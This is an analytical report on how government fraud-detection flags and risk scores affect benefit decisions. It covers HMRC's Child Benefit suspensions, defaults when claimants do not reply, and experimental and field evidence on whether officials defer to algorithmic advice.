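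There is no reason to doubt these statements, but they don't cover what staff had in front of them when they stopped the money. A conscientious official who followed the process had a name, a travel record and an instruction to suspend. The checks that remained before suspension were for people who had died, no longer received Child Benefit, were already under investigation, or worked abroad for the government. None tested whether the flagged person was still living in Britain.

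The official could not weigh evidence on residence until the claimant supplied some or HMRC restored the PAYE check. If the claimant did not respond, the official still made the final decision, but based it on little more than the original match.

### The results

HMRC's 61% for the pilot leaves out the people whom the PAYE check had already removed. To compare the two stages fairly, the National Audit Office counted every match that HMRC investigated. These are its figures as of April 2026:

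| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The 527 people cleared in the pilot never lost a payment, but HMRC had already suspended payments to the 5,327 cleared in the rollout. In total, HMRC later accepted that 14,156 of the claimants whose payments it suspended, or 59%, were eligible. A summary on the National Audit Office's website gives the number of eligible claimants suspended without warning as "over 8000", which appears to leave out those cleared by the restored check.

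Removing the check explains only part of the harm. If HMRC had cleared those 5,327 people at the start, it would still have suspended 18,467 claimants, and at least 8,829 of them (48%) would have been eligible.

HMRC said the fall from 54% to 38% happened because it had let people confirm their eligibility by phone. It added that the simplified PAYE check was less robust than the original and favoured the claimant. The National Audit Office thought the phone calls had probably lowered the standard of evidence.

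If HMRC is right, some people living abroad may have persuaded officials to restore their benefit. But some of the people HMRC found ineligible in the pilot may have been living in Britain without the documents to prove it. We can't tell from the results which explanation is correct, because they depend on who met HMRC's demands for evidence, and HMRC changed those demands. The longer search period may have contributed too, because an absence four years ago is poor evidence of where someone lives now.

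In Northern Ireland the match hardly worked. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there and found 744 of them (90%) eligible, according to a September letter from Marks (2026) to the Treasury Committee. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, had told the committee in January that the pilot probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which may have been too few for the problem to show. That is doubtful, because if the hit rate among those cases was near 10%, 140 were enough to distinguish it from 61%, provided that somebody looked at Northern Ireland separately.

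### What "ineligible" means when nobody replies

HMRC ended the claims of people who did not respond. The published results have no separate category for them, so they must be counted among those "found ineligible", along with people who admitted that they had moved abroad and people whose evidence HMRC rejected. The National Audit Office does not say how many people did not respond. Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, told an MP that HMRC also had no breakdown of the types of fraud and error it had found.

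The best clue comes from what Marks told the Treasury Committee in January 2026. He said that HMRC had found 1,109 claimants non-compliant and still had about 5,600 enquiries open. In the open cases, he said, the claimant had not responded to calls or letters and so "is deemed to have left the country".

If HMRC ended all 5,600 of those claims, non-responders made up about 60% of the 9,300 people it counted as ineligible by July. This is a rough estimate because HMRC later found that its January figures wrongly included cases it had assessed but never opened, according to a summary of the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The corrected number of enquiries still open at the end of December was about 10,000, and HMRC has not said how many of those claimants had failed to respond.

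The corrected monthly figures in Marks's September letter also suggest that there were many:

| End of month | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |

By the end of December, 8% of the closed cases had ended in a finding of ineligibility. HMRC closed about 9,500 more in the next two months, and roughly 90% of those ended that way. We would expect this if people who can prove their eligibility do so quickly, and HMRC waits until the extended deadlines have passed to close the cases of people who don't reply. Complicated cases may also explain some of the rise, since HMRC sometimes has to wait for information from other countries.

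Failure to reply is still evidence that a family has left Britain. People who have emigrated are less likely to receive a letter sent to their old address, and a parent in Britain who stops getting £45 a week has a good reason to call. The strength of that evidence depends on how often eligible families fail to reply. Suppose HMRC flags 1,000 families, half of whom have left, and 450 of the 500 who left don't reply. If 25 of the 500 families still in Britain also don't reply, about 5% of the terminations for not replying are wrong. If 150 of them don't reply, 25% are wrong. HMRC could measure this error rate by tracing a random sample of non-responders through school or medical records, but it has published no such test.

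Some of the original findings were wrong. In November 2025 Tomlinson told Parliament that 933 of the 3,656 people investigated in the pilot were eligible, so nearly three-quarters were not. By the time the National Audit Office reported, the number of eligible claimants had risen to 1,411. HMRC had therefore reclassified 478 people, or almost 18% of those it first counted as ineligible. The Detail had reported in March that about 14% of the pilot's ineligible findings were overturned on appeal.

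Fewer decisions have been reversed in the rollout so far. The number of claimants counted as ineligible fell from 9,600 in February to 9,300 in July, and Marks expected that the remaining challenges might lower the rate by about one more percentage point. These corrections depend on people challenging the decision, so they provide little information about eligible families who never replied.

### The savings and the second attempt

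HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs, less than half of the £128 million it had initially assumed for the year. The estimate is based on about 9,500 ineligible claims, or roughly £6,300 each. A family with two children would take more than two and a half years to receive that much, so the figure probably includes payments that HMRC would have made well into the future. If HMRC wrongly ended a claim because an eligible family didn't reply, the family's lost payments also count as a saving.

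In March 2026 HMRC started again with a different process. It restored the PAYE check at the start and added ferry and rail journeys to the travel data. It also excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and claims for children born after the absence. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it ends the claim. The first form has at most 18 questions, and people who were away for less than eight weeks can sign a declaration instead of answering them all.

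HMRC opened only 50 enquiries a week at first, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case. If a family doesn't reply to the second letter, HMRC still ends the claim by default and works out how much the family owes, but this happens later than it did before.

By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Marks reported that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout, and took this as a sign that the scheme still finds a lot of ineligible claims.

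The new process probably does work better, but comparing its rate with the first rollout's 39% overstates the improvement. The 39% includes the 5,327 people cleared by the late PAYE check, and the new process removes such people before an enquiry opens. Without them, the first rollout's rate was about 51%, so there is no sign yet that the match has become better at finding people who have left. The new process's final rate may well be higher than half, because eligible claimants' cases closed first in the first rollout. Part of any increase would again come from people who did not reply. The clearer improvement is that an eligible family that replies on time should no longer lose its payments while HMRC checks.

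HMRC planned to revise its savings estimate for the 2026 Autumn Budget. In his September letter, Marks warned that the total would fall short of the £350 million the government announced in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC was considering searching for absences over a longer period, with safeguards against opening enquiries into absences from before the claim began.

### Other payments that stop by default

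DWP used to suspend Universal Credit claims that its fraud-detection software had flagged. Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, told MPs, "We used to suspend all the cases, and now we don't suspend". According to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*, DWP now puts a claim on hold only if the claimant fails to respond to investigators. Couling said the department had changed its approach after feedback from claimants and elected representatives. It had also cleared its pandemic backlog, so officials could look at flagged claims sooner.

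DWP has never said how many claims it suspended under the old policy, so nobody outside the department can work out how many people with correct claims went without money, or for how long. Even after the change, high-risk requests for advances still have to wait for a caseworker.

After criminals heavily defrauded its unemployment insurance system during the pandemic, California halted payments around the end of 2020 on about 1.1 million claims that software from a contractor, Thomson Reuters, had flagged as suspicious. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on spending, reported in *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) that more than 600,000 of those claims were later confirmed as legitimate. The rest were not necessarily fraudulent, since some might have belonged to unemployed workers who couldn't get through the identity check.

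In the United States, a missed reply can also cost a family a tax credit. The Earned Income Tax Credit tops up the incomes of low-paid workers, most of them parents. When the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) questions a claim, it usually audits it by post, and it often withholds the credit during the audit. It may ask a parent to prove that a child lived with them for more than half the year. If the parent doesn't answer, or the letter never arrives, the IRS sends a formal notice giving them 90 days to petition the Tax Court. After that it disallows the credit, even if no official has seen evidence about where the child lived.

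A 2004 study by the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, found that 43% of people who asked the agency to reconsider such audits received additional credit. Those who did ended up with 96% of their original claim on average. People with good evidence are more likely to ask for reconsideration, so the error rate among all disallowed credits was probably lower than 43%.

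## Do officials defer to the computer? Experiments

A flagged claimant who sends in her evidence on time still needs an official to believe it. If the flag makes the official doubt good evidence or stop looking for it, human review will catch fewer false positives than the agency expects.

Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow a computer's output despite contrary evidence, or don't look for such evidence because the computer has already given an answer. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong alert. For example, an official might end a correct claim because the system flagged a mismatch, even though the payslips in the file explain it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. An official might check the savings that the system flagged, find them in order, and overlook a mistake in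 the rent that has left the claimant underpaid for a year.

### When relying on a flag is reasonable

Taking a flag into account does not by itself make an official biased. In the earlier example, a flag was real evidence, because 30% of flagged claims were wrong, compared with 10% of all claims. Suppose a flagged claimant produces a document that 90% of people with correct claims could supply, but only 10% of people with wrong claims could. The chance that her claim is wrong falls from 30% to about 4.5%. If a randomly chosen claimant produced the same document, the chance would fall from 10% to about 1.2%.

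The official is therefore right to be slightly more suspicious of the flagged claimant, but would be wrong to act as if the risk were still 30%. Automation bias is the weight an official gives the flag beyond what its accuracy justifies. Officials can rarely work out how much weight is justified, because they rarely know the system's hit rate.

The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or giving a computer's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. An official who makes this mistake clears incorrect claims that the system correctly flagged.

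Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches what officials already believe, including stereotypes. It can be hard to spot in an average. If officials accept nearly every flag on migrants' claims and dismiss many equally good flags on other people's claims, their overall rate of agreement with the system may look sensible.

### What a valid test needs

Aviation research established the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, well before agencies used machine learning to score claims. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues gave people automated aids that sometimes disagreed with other indicators, and found that people tended to follow the aid. They described automation bias as using automation as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Researchers' two main explanations are that people believe automated systems are superior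 and that they avoid demanding mental work when they can.

A good test of automation bias still needs the deliberate conflict that these studies created, and the researchers have to know that the advice is wrong. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. That measure alone can't distinguish bias from good judgment, because someone who agrees with a system 80% of the time may be agreeing only when it is right.

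Participants also need to see, or be able to find, evidence against the advice. Otherwise, they have no reason to doubt the advice when it is wrong.

Finally, the test needs a comparison group. A group that gets no advice shows how much the advice changed people's decisions, while a group that gets the same advice from a human expert shows whether people treat a computer differently from a person. Few experiments on officials meet all these conditions.

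### The Dutch teacher experiments

The best-known test in public administration used the second kind of comparison. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined that they sat on a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year, and they had to choose which one to let go.

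For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Half read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and half that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe.

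The table gives the share who followed the score and let the lowest-scoring teacher go. The odds ratio compares the odds of following an algorithm with the odds of following an expert, and a value of 1 means no difference.

| Study | Algorithm | Human expert | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
| 2: 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
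| 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

None of the studies found that people followed the algorithm more often than the expert, and the civil servants followed it less often. Around 80% or more of each group followed the written evaluation instead of either. The first two studies combined are large enough to rule out a big preference for algorithms among citizens, but not a small one. If 10.5% follow an expert, the confidence interval includes rates of up to about 15% for an algorithm.

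The second and third studies also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname, and for others she was called El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. This analysis included only participants of Dutch descent. The percentages are again the share of participants who let her go.

| | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
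|---|---|---|
| Study 2, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Study 2, human expert | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Study 3, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Study 3, human expert | 10.7% | 7.1% |

In study 2, participants followed a low score more often when it belonged to the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (12.3% against 8.6% overall, an odds ratio of 1.50). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that selective adherence affects human and algorithmic advice alike. The evidence is fairly weak because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.95 to 2.40 and the result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), although the researchers had predicted the direction.

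Most of the gap also came from people who thought an expert had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the gap was one percentage point. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that algorithms reduce the problem. It also provides only weak evidence that people adhere selectively to algorithms in particular.

In study 3 the pattern reversed, and civil servants were less likely to let the Moroccan-Dutch teacher go (5.0% against 8.3%).

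### Did a scandal change the answers?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's preferred explanation is the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority used a risk model that took nationality into account. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The civil servants took the survey in February, and a third of them mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

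One comparison supports this explanation. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the expert, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But these people may have differed from their colleagues in other ways, and the group is small.

The civil servants may also have given the answers they thought they should give, particularly since the survey panel had links to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge this possibility but think the reaction was authentic. Study 3 changed both the participants and the timing, so it can't show whether civil servants are less prone to selective adherence than citizens or were unusually alert that month. If the scandal made them more alert, the effect may have faded since.

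### From the school board to the fraud desk

The experiments made it easy to resist the score because the contrary evidence was next to it in a small table, and participants could read both in under a minute. An investigator, however, may have to request bank statements, wait for them and go through three months of transactions before finding anything that contradicts a flag. The experiments tested whether people ignore evidence they can see, but not whether they stop looking for evidence they would have to gather.

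Participants could also override the score without ignoring a possible problem, because they could let go the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead. An investigator with one flagged claim must either act on the flag or clear the claimant.

The teachers were fictional too, so there was no right answer. Someone who believed the score was 95% accurate could reasonably have followed it, and some people who ignored it may have shown algorithm aversion. The experiments are therefore better at comparing how much people trust two sources than at measuring how often relying on either source leads to mistakes.

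### Equal trust can still mean heavy reliance

Officials can rely heavily on a computer even if an experiment finds that they trust it no more than a human expert. Suppose 10% of officials would reject a certain correct claim if they saw only the file, but 50% would reject it if either a computer or an experienced colleague gave them the same warning. An experiment that compared the computer with the colleague would find no difference, even though either warning would raise the share of officials who rejected the claim by 40 percentage points.

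Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared algorithmic advice with human advice because earlier studies had compared it only with no advice. Those studies couldn't show whether people were responding to the algorithm or would have responded to any expert's number. That is a good reason if the question is whether computers have special authority, but for a falsely flagged claimant, the question is whether the official would have cleared her without the flag.

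In the Dutch experiments, participants probably relied little on either source. Between 6% and 11% chose to dismiss the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. A similar share followed the score, so it may have influenced very few people. It is hard to be sure because the experiments had no group that saw no score.

Even when officials trust software and colleagues equally, replacing colleagues with software can increase the number of wrong decisions. An experienced colleague might question a few claims a week, while a model can flag thousands overnight. If officials uphold the same share of false warnings from each, they will wrongly reject many more claims because of the model.

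### Police officers and escape routes

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested how Dutch police officers weigh a computer's advice against their professional knowledge. They gave 124 officers up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and asked where they would go to cut off the suspects. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of two locations.

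Interviews with other officers had shown which location most would choose by instinct. After a cash machine robbery, for example, they expected the suspects to flee by motorway. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the location most officers would choose or the other one, and whether it explained why.

Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Across 294 completed scenarios, they trusted advice that went against their professional instinct about 0.38 points less than advice that agreed with it (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations made no statistically significant difference. Selten and colleagues concluded that officers do not trust AI blindly and are more prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports their existing beliefs.

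The result on trust is fairly convincing, but the inference from it to bias is less convincing. An experienced officer has good reason to trust a recommendation less when it conflicts with what she knows about robberies. To show bias, the experiment needed scenarios in which the officers' instinct was known to be wrong.

The loss of trust was fairly small. Advice that contradicted officers' instincts still scored between 4.7 and 5.0 for trust on average, above the middle of the scale. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation, so a gap of 0.38 points would correspond to about 10% higher odds. The experiment originally included a group that received no recommendation, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it did not fit their hypotheses. That group could have helped to show how much the advice changed where officers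 went.

A fraud investigator usually has less basis for disagreeing with the computer than the officers did. The officers knew how robbers tend to escape, but an investigator opening a file knows only that the system flagged the claimant. The investigator's first impression may come from the flag itself, and evidence that fits that impression may then seem more convincing. Any prior beliefs investigators do have are more likely to be about types of claimant, which is where selective adherence could do harm.

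### Overriding the advice and still absorbing its bias

For the largest of these experiments with professionals, a study of discrimination, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

The researchers had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that measured whether they would repay a loan. They then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models used neither.

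Each professional saw 12 pairs of these applicants, chose whom to hire or lend to, and earned money based on how a chosen applicant had actually performed. About a third of the professionals got no AI advice, a third got advice from a fair model, and a third got advice from a generic model. The researchers told the generic-model group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed neither model much. Even when the AI's recommendation was strongest, they chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They would have earned more by always following the advice. Bankers with the generic model chose applicants who repaid 109.8 points on average, while the applicants it recommended would have repaid 119.8. Some of this gap may be artificial, because the researchers had trained the models on the same pool of applicants.

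Gaudeul and colleagues called this algorithm aversion in their conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. But the advice still affected whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians.

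These findings are compatible because a small effect on each decision can add up if it is always in the same direction. Suppose reviewers reject 20% of a group's correct claims without a risk score and 25% with one. Most reviewers could truthfully say that the score hadn't changed their decision on most claims. But over 100,000 correct claims, 5,000 more people would lose money they were entitled to. Reviewers' individual prejudices differ and may partly cancel out, but a model has the same bias wherever the agency uses it.

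Overseers in the study were not very likely to follow the AI's advice, whether or not it was programmed to be fair. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that they "largely ignored AI advice". In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre wrote that they were "just as likely" to follow an AI that was programmed to be fair as one that was not. This common summary is easy to misread as saying that they accepted whatever the computer recommended.

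The professionals' own preferences had about as much influence with AI as without it, so there is no sign that the advice strengthened personal prejudice. Adding a human did not remove the model's prejudice, however. In follow-up interviews, the 13 volunteers tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

The setting differs from fraud work in ways that could have made the result either larger or smaller. Without advice, the professionals chose no better than chance, so they had little way to recognise a bad recommendation, whereas an investigator can ask for documents. They also chose between two people based on six characteristics, including gender and nationality. This made discrimination unusually easy to measure, but most benefits decisions don't involve choosing one claimant over another.

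### Experiments with benefits staff

Recent experiments are closer to benefits work. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, provide the clearest evidence that wrong advice does damage. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP food assistance. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

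A control group of 31 caseworkers answered unaided. The other 94 saw suggestions that seemed to come from a chatbot, though the researchers had written both the correct and incorrect ones in advance. They varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%. The experiment therefore included advice known to be wrong and a comparison group without advice, both of which the Dutch experiments lacked.

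The unaided caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those shown suggestions from the least accurate chatbots (53–73% correct) averaged 57%, and those shown suggestions from the most accurate (96–100%) averaged 76%. But when a suggestion was wrong, caseworkers did much worse than the unaided group. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds, which means many of them gave a wrong answer to a question they could probably have answered correctly by themselves.

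The same experiment found that caseworkers underused good advice. On the hardest questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, compared with 22% for the control group and the 100% they would have scored by copying every suggestion. They didn't know the chatbot was always right, so some caution was reasonable. Still, the results suggest that the same person can rely on advice both too much and too little, because someone who can't tell good advice from bad will make both mistakes.

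These caseworkers help claimants rather than investigate them or decide their claims. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up, so they had only their own knowledge to help them spot a wrong suggestion. An investigator who can consult the rules and the file might catch more errors. On the other hand, an experienced caseworker may remember the correct answer to a question about the rules, but an investigator can't know from memory whether a claimant's savings belong to her or her mother.

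*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with unemployment benefit adjudicators in Colorado. The trial used real past cases to test a tool that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers. Adjudicators could edit, delete or add to the drafts, and a quality assurance team assessed the results.

The adjudicators rated the tool highly, and the questions were much better than those in the historical files. But colleagues who worked without the tool in the same trial did just as well and took no longer. If the researchers had compared the tool only with past practice, they would have credited it with an improvement that had some other cause, which is why a test needs a group without advice. The trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't measure automation bias.

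In another 2026 study, Arni and Körtner's *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, employment agency caseworkers received predictions about real jobseekers. The caseworkers changed their behaviour, but not in the way the designers intended.

### Who takes part, and what they can miss

Many of the experiments that found automation bias used people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task that resembled their own job, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent.

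Training seems to matter too. In an aircraft identification task in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, while cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so training may not explain the difference.

Fraud investigators are experts doing their own job, so we might expect less automation bias from them than from online workers. But they may also have used the same system for years, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials get used to algorithms that usually work, as happened with pilots. Experiments can't test this when participants first see the system in a 10-minute survey. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that over-reliance on risk scores is a predictable result of how fraud examiners make decisions under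 pressure. This is plausible, but he is arguing for how agencies should design their systems and doesn't report an experiment.

Researchers have studied errors of omission even less. The Dutch, police and Joint Research Centre experiments all gave participants a recommendation to accept or reject, so none could show what people overlook when the system raises no concern. *What is Human in Judgment?* also leaves errors of omission to future research.

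Researchers could test deference directly using closed cases in which later evidence had established the truth. They could randomly give investigators the same file with a computer's flag, a colleague's warning, or neither, and let them request further documents. They could then compare how many correct claims each group rejected and how much evidence it requested first. If some files also contained an error unrelated to the flag, the experiment would also test whether investigators overlook problems the computer didn't flag. None of the studies described here ran such an experiment with benefit fraud investigators.

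## How officials use risk scores at work

Studies at real agencies examine decisions that count, but researchers usually don't know which advice is wrong, as they would in an experiment. Some of these studies measure agreement, meaning how often officials do what the score suggests. Others measure how much decisions or outcomes change when officials can see the score. A few measure how accurate the resulting decisions are.

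A high rate of agreement between officials and automated flags doesn't prove that officials defer to the software. They may agree because both rely on the same evidence, such as an undeclared bank account, or because developers trained the model on officials' past decisions. Suppose officials at agency A uphold 75% of flags but would have reached the same conclusion as the flag in 70% of those cases without seeing it. Officials at agency B uphold 55% but would otherwise have reached the flag's conclusion in only 30%. Seeing the flags then raises agreement by 25 percentage points at agency B, compared with 5 at agency A.

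### Student grants in the Netherlands

Dutch students can receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents, and some claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, the education agency DUO looked for these students using an algorithm that *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes as simple and rule-based. It gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on their type of education, age, and the distance between their registered address and their parents'. Vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents scored higher.

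Staff then went through the students in each region, starting with the highest scores, and chose whom to check. According to PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), an investigation for the education ministry, staff excluded groups such as students in student housing, students with children and married students. Those who remained could expect a home visit, after which DUO decided whether they had misused the grant.

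In 2023 journalists reported that these checks fell mostly on students with a migration background. DUO commissioned the non-profit Algorithm Audit to find out where the disparity arose. The non-profit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) followed two groups of grant recipients through the process, using national statistics on where students and their parents were born. The table shows the share with a non-European migration background at each stage.

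| Stage | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All students with the grant | 22% | 39% |
| Students the profile rated high risk | 36% | 38% |
| Students whom staff selected for a check | 63% | 69% |
| Students whom DUO found to be misusing the grant | 86% | 76% |

In 2014 the profile rated students with a non-European background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. The profile didn't use students' background, but those with a non-European background were more likely to be in lower-level vocational education and to live near their parents. Staff then widened the gap. Among students rated high risk, they selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Over the process up to that point, the ratio was 6.2.

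The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the profile and the staff each contributed to the disparity in checks. If staff had selected the same share of every group within each risk class, they would have checked students with a non-European background about 1.7 times as often as other students. They actually checked them about six times as often. Some of the difference may come from staff starting with the highest scores, but probably not most of it. Even in the highest risk category, students with a non-European background made up 44%, compared with 74% of the high-risk students whom staff selected.

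By 2019 the profile no longer added to the disparity. It rated students with a non-European background as high risk slightly less often (0.9 times), partly because it put students whose parents' address was unknown in a separate category, and many of those students were migrants. Staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

Deference can't explain this pattern, because staff who simply followed the profile would have produced a smaller gap. Agreement rates wouldn't help much in diagnosing it either, because they depend on how agreement is measured. In 2014 about three quarters of the students staff selected came from the high-risk class, but staff passed over 94% of the students in that class.

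Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, though it did not investigate what caused the disparity. It suggested that the work instructions may have been responsible. For example, staff left out student houses and looked at whether a student was registered with relatives and how many people shared the home. Rules like these could produce a large disparity without any official considering a student's background. PwC concluded that nobody could reproduce how staff had made their selections, so this explanation is hard to check now.

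### Were the staff finding more misuse?

Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings against students with a non-European background mostly to excessive checking. But checking a group more often doesn't by itself increase the share of checks that find misuse, and in Algorithm Audit's own figures that share was higher for these students. In 2014, about 60% of visits to them ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% of visits to everyone else. In 2019, the figures were about 51% and 32%.

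The students staff picked from this group may really have been more likely to be living at home, because staff had useful information that the profile lacked. Alternatively, inspectors or DUO staff may have interpreted the same evidence more harshly when the student had a migration background. PwC found that a small number of employees carried out the analysis, the selection and the final decision, with little quality control. An official who had picked out a student as suspicious could therefore also judge the result of the visit.

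Students who objected to a finding succeeded equally often whatever their background, which is weak evidence that no group was treated more harshly. A large random sample would be better evidence, but DUO's samples were too small to show whether misuse was more common in one group. Even if it was, honest students with a non-European background still bore a greater burden, because they were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to have a visit that found no misuse.

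In *Vragen van het lid Soepboer* (2024), his written answers to an MP, education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf accepted that human involvement does not necessarily correct an algorithm's bias and had strengthened it in this case. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled that DUO's use of the algorithm was discriminatory and unlawful, as Computable reported. Removing the algorithm would have left most of the disparity in place if staff had kept selecting students in the same way.

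### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, Michigan's unemployment insurance system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of those it reviewed, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

The 93% figure applies to cases that the computer decided (Associated Press, 2017), but people have since used it to describe the whole system. Dale (2023), writing as the agency's director, cited it without mentioning that staff had taken part in many other cases.

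The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped using its computer system to decide fraud cases in August 2015. It later began reviewing about 28,000 other cases that the system had identified but which had "some level of staff involvement". By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

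Fraud findings with some human involvement were wrong about half as often as those the computer made alone, but staff may have caught far more than half of the computer's mistakes. For example, staff might have received 1,000 flagged cases, of which 930 were wrong, the same rate as in the cases the computer decided alone. If they upheld all 70 correct flags and 47.5% of their fraud findings were wrong, they must have upheld about 63 wrong flags and dismissed the other 867, or about 93% of the computer's mistakes.

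We can't tell how much staff involvement helped, because the review covered only fraud findings and left out any flags that staff dismissed. If the agency sent staff a different mix of cases, in which only 47.5% of the flags were wrong to begin with, staff could have approved every flag without looking and had the same error rate.

In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged the claimant's quarterly wages. Averaging can make someone who earned all their money in one month look as if they had worked for the whole quarter. Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same kind of mistake with annual income. Each of these reversed cases had led to a fraud finding even though a person was involved.

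This could be automation bias, but the staff may also have been following the agency's method for calculating earnings. If they were told to treat averaged wages as valid evidence, even a sceptical official might have confirmed the result. The cause made little difference to claimants, since nearly half of the reviewed accusations that staff had handled were not upheld.

### A randomised trial in child protection

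The strongest field evidence comes from child protection rather than benefits. Agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and can't investigate every family, so some use a model to help staff choose.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial involving 4,681 children in a Colorado county. A model gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the child welfare agency would place them in foster care within two years. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation. Teams of about five people listened to each allegation and could then look up the score for a randomly chosen set of households. They discussed each case until they agreed whether to investigate.

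The trial measured the effect of having the score and whether the results were better, using hospital records that the agency had no part in producing. If Grimon and Mills had counted only the problems the agency's investigators found, they would have missed what happened to children whose families the teams decided not to investigate.

Children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries if the team could see the score, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17 (p = 0.068, so a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the score had no effect). An index combining six types of admission linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six types in advance, but not the way to combine them. All six were less common when the team could see the score, so a real benefit seems likely, but its size is uncertain and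 the result needs to be replicated.

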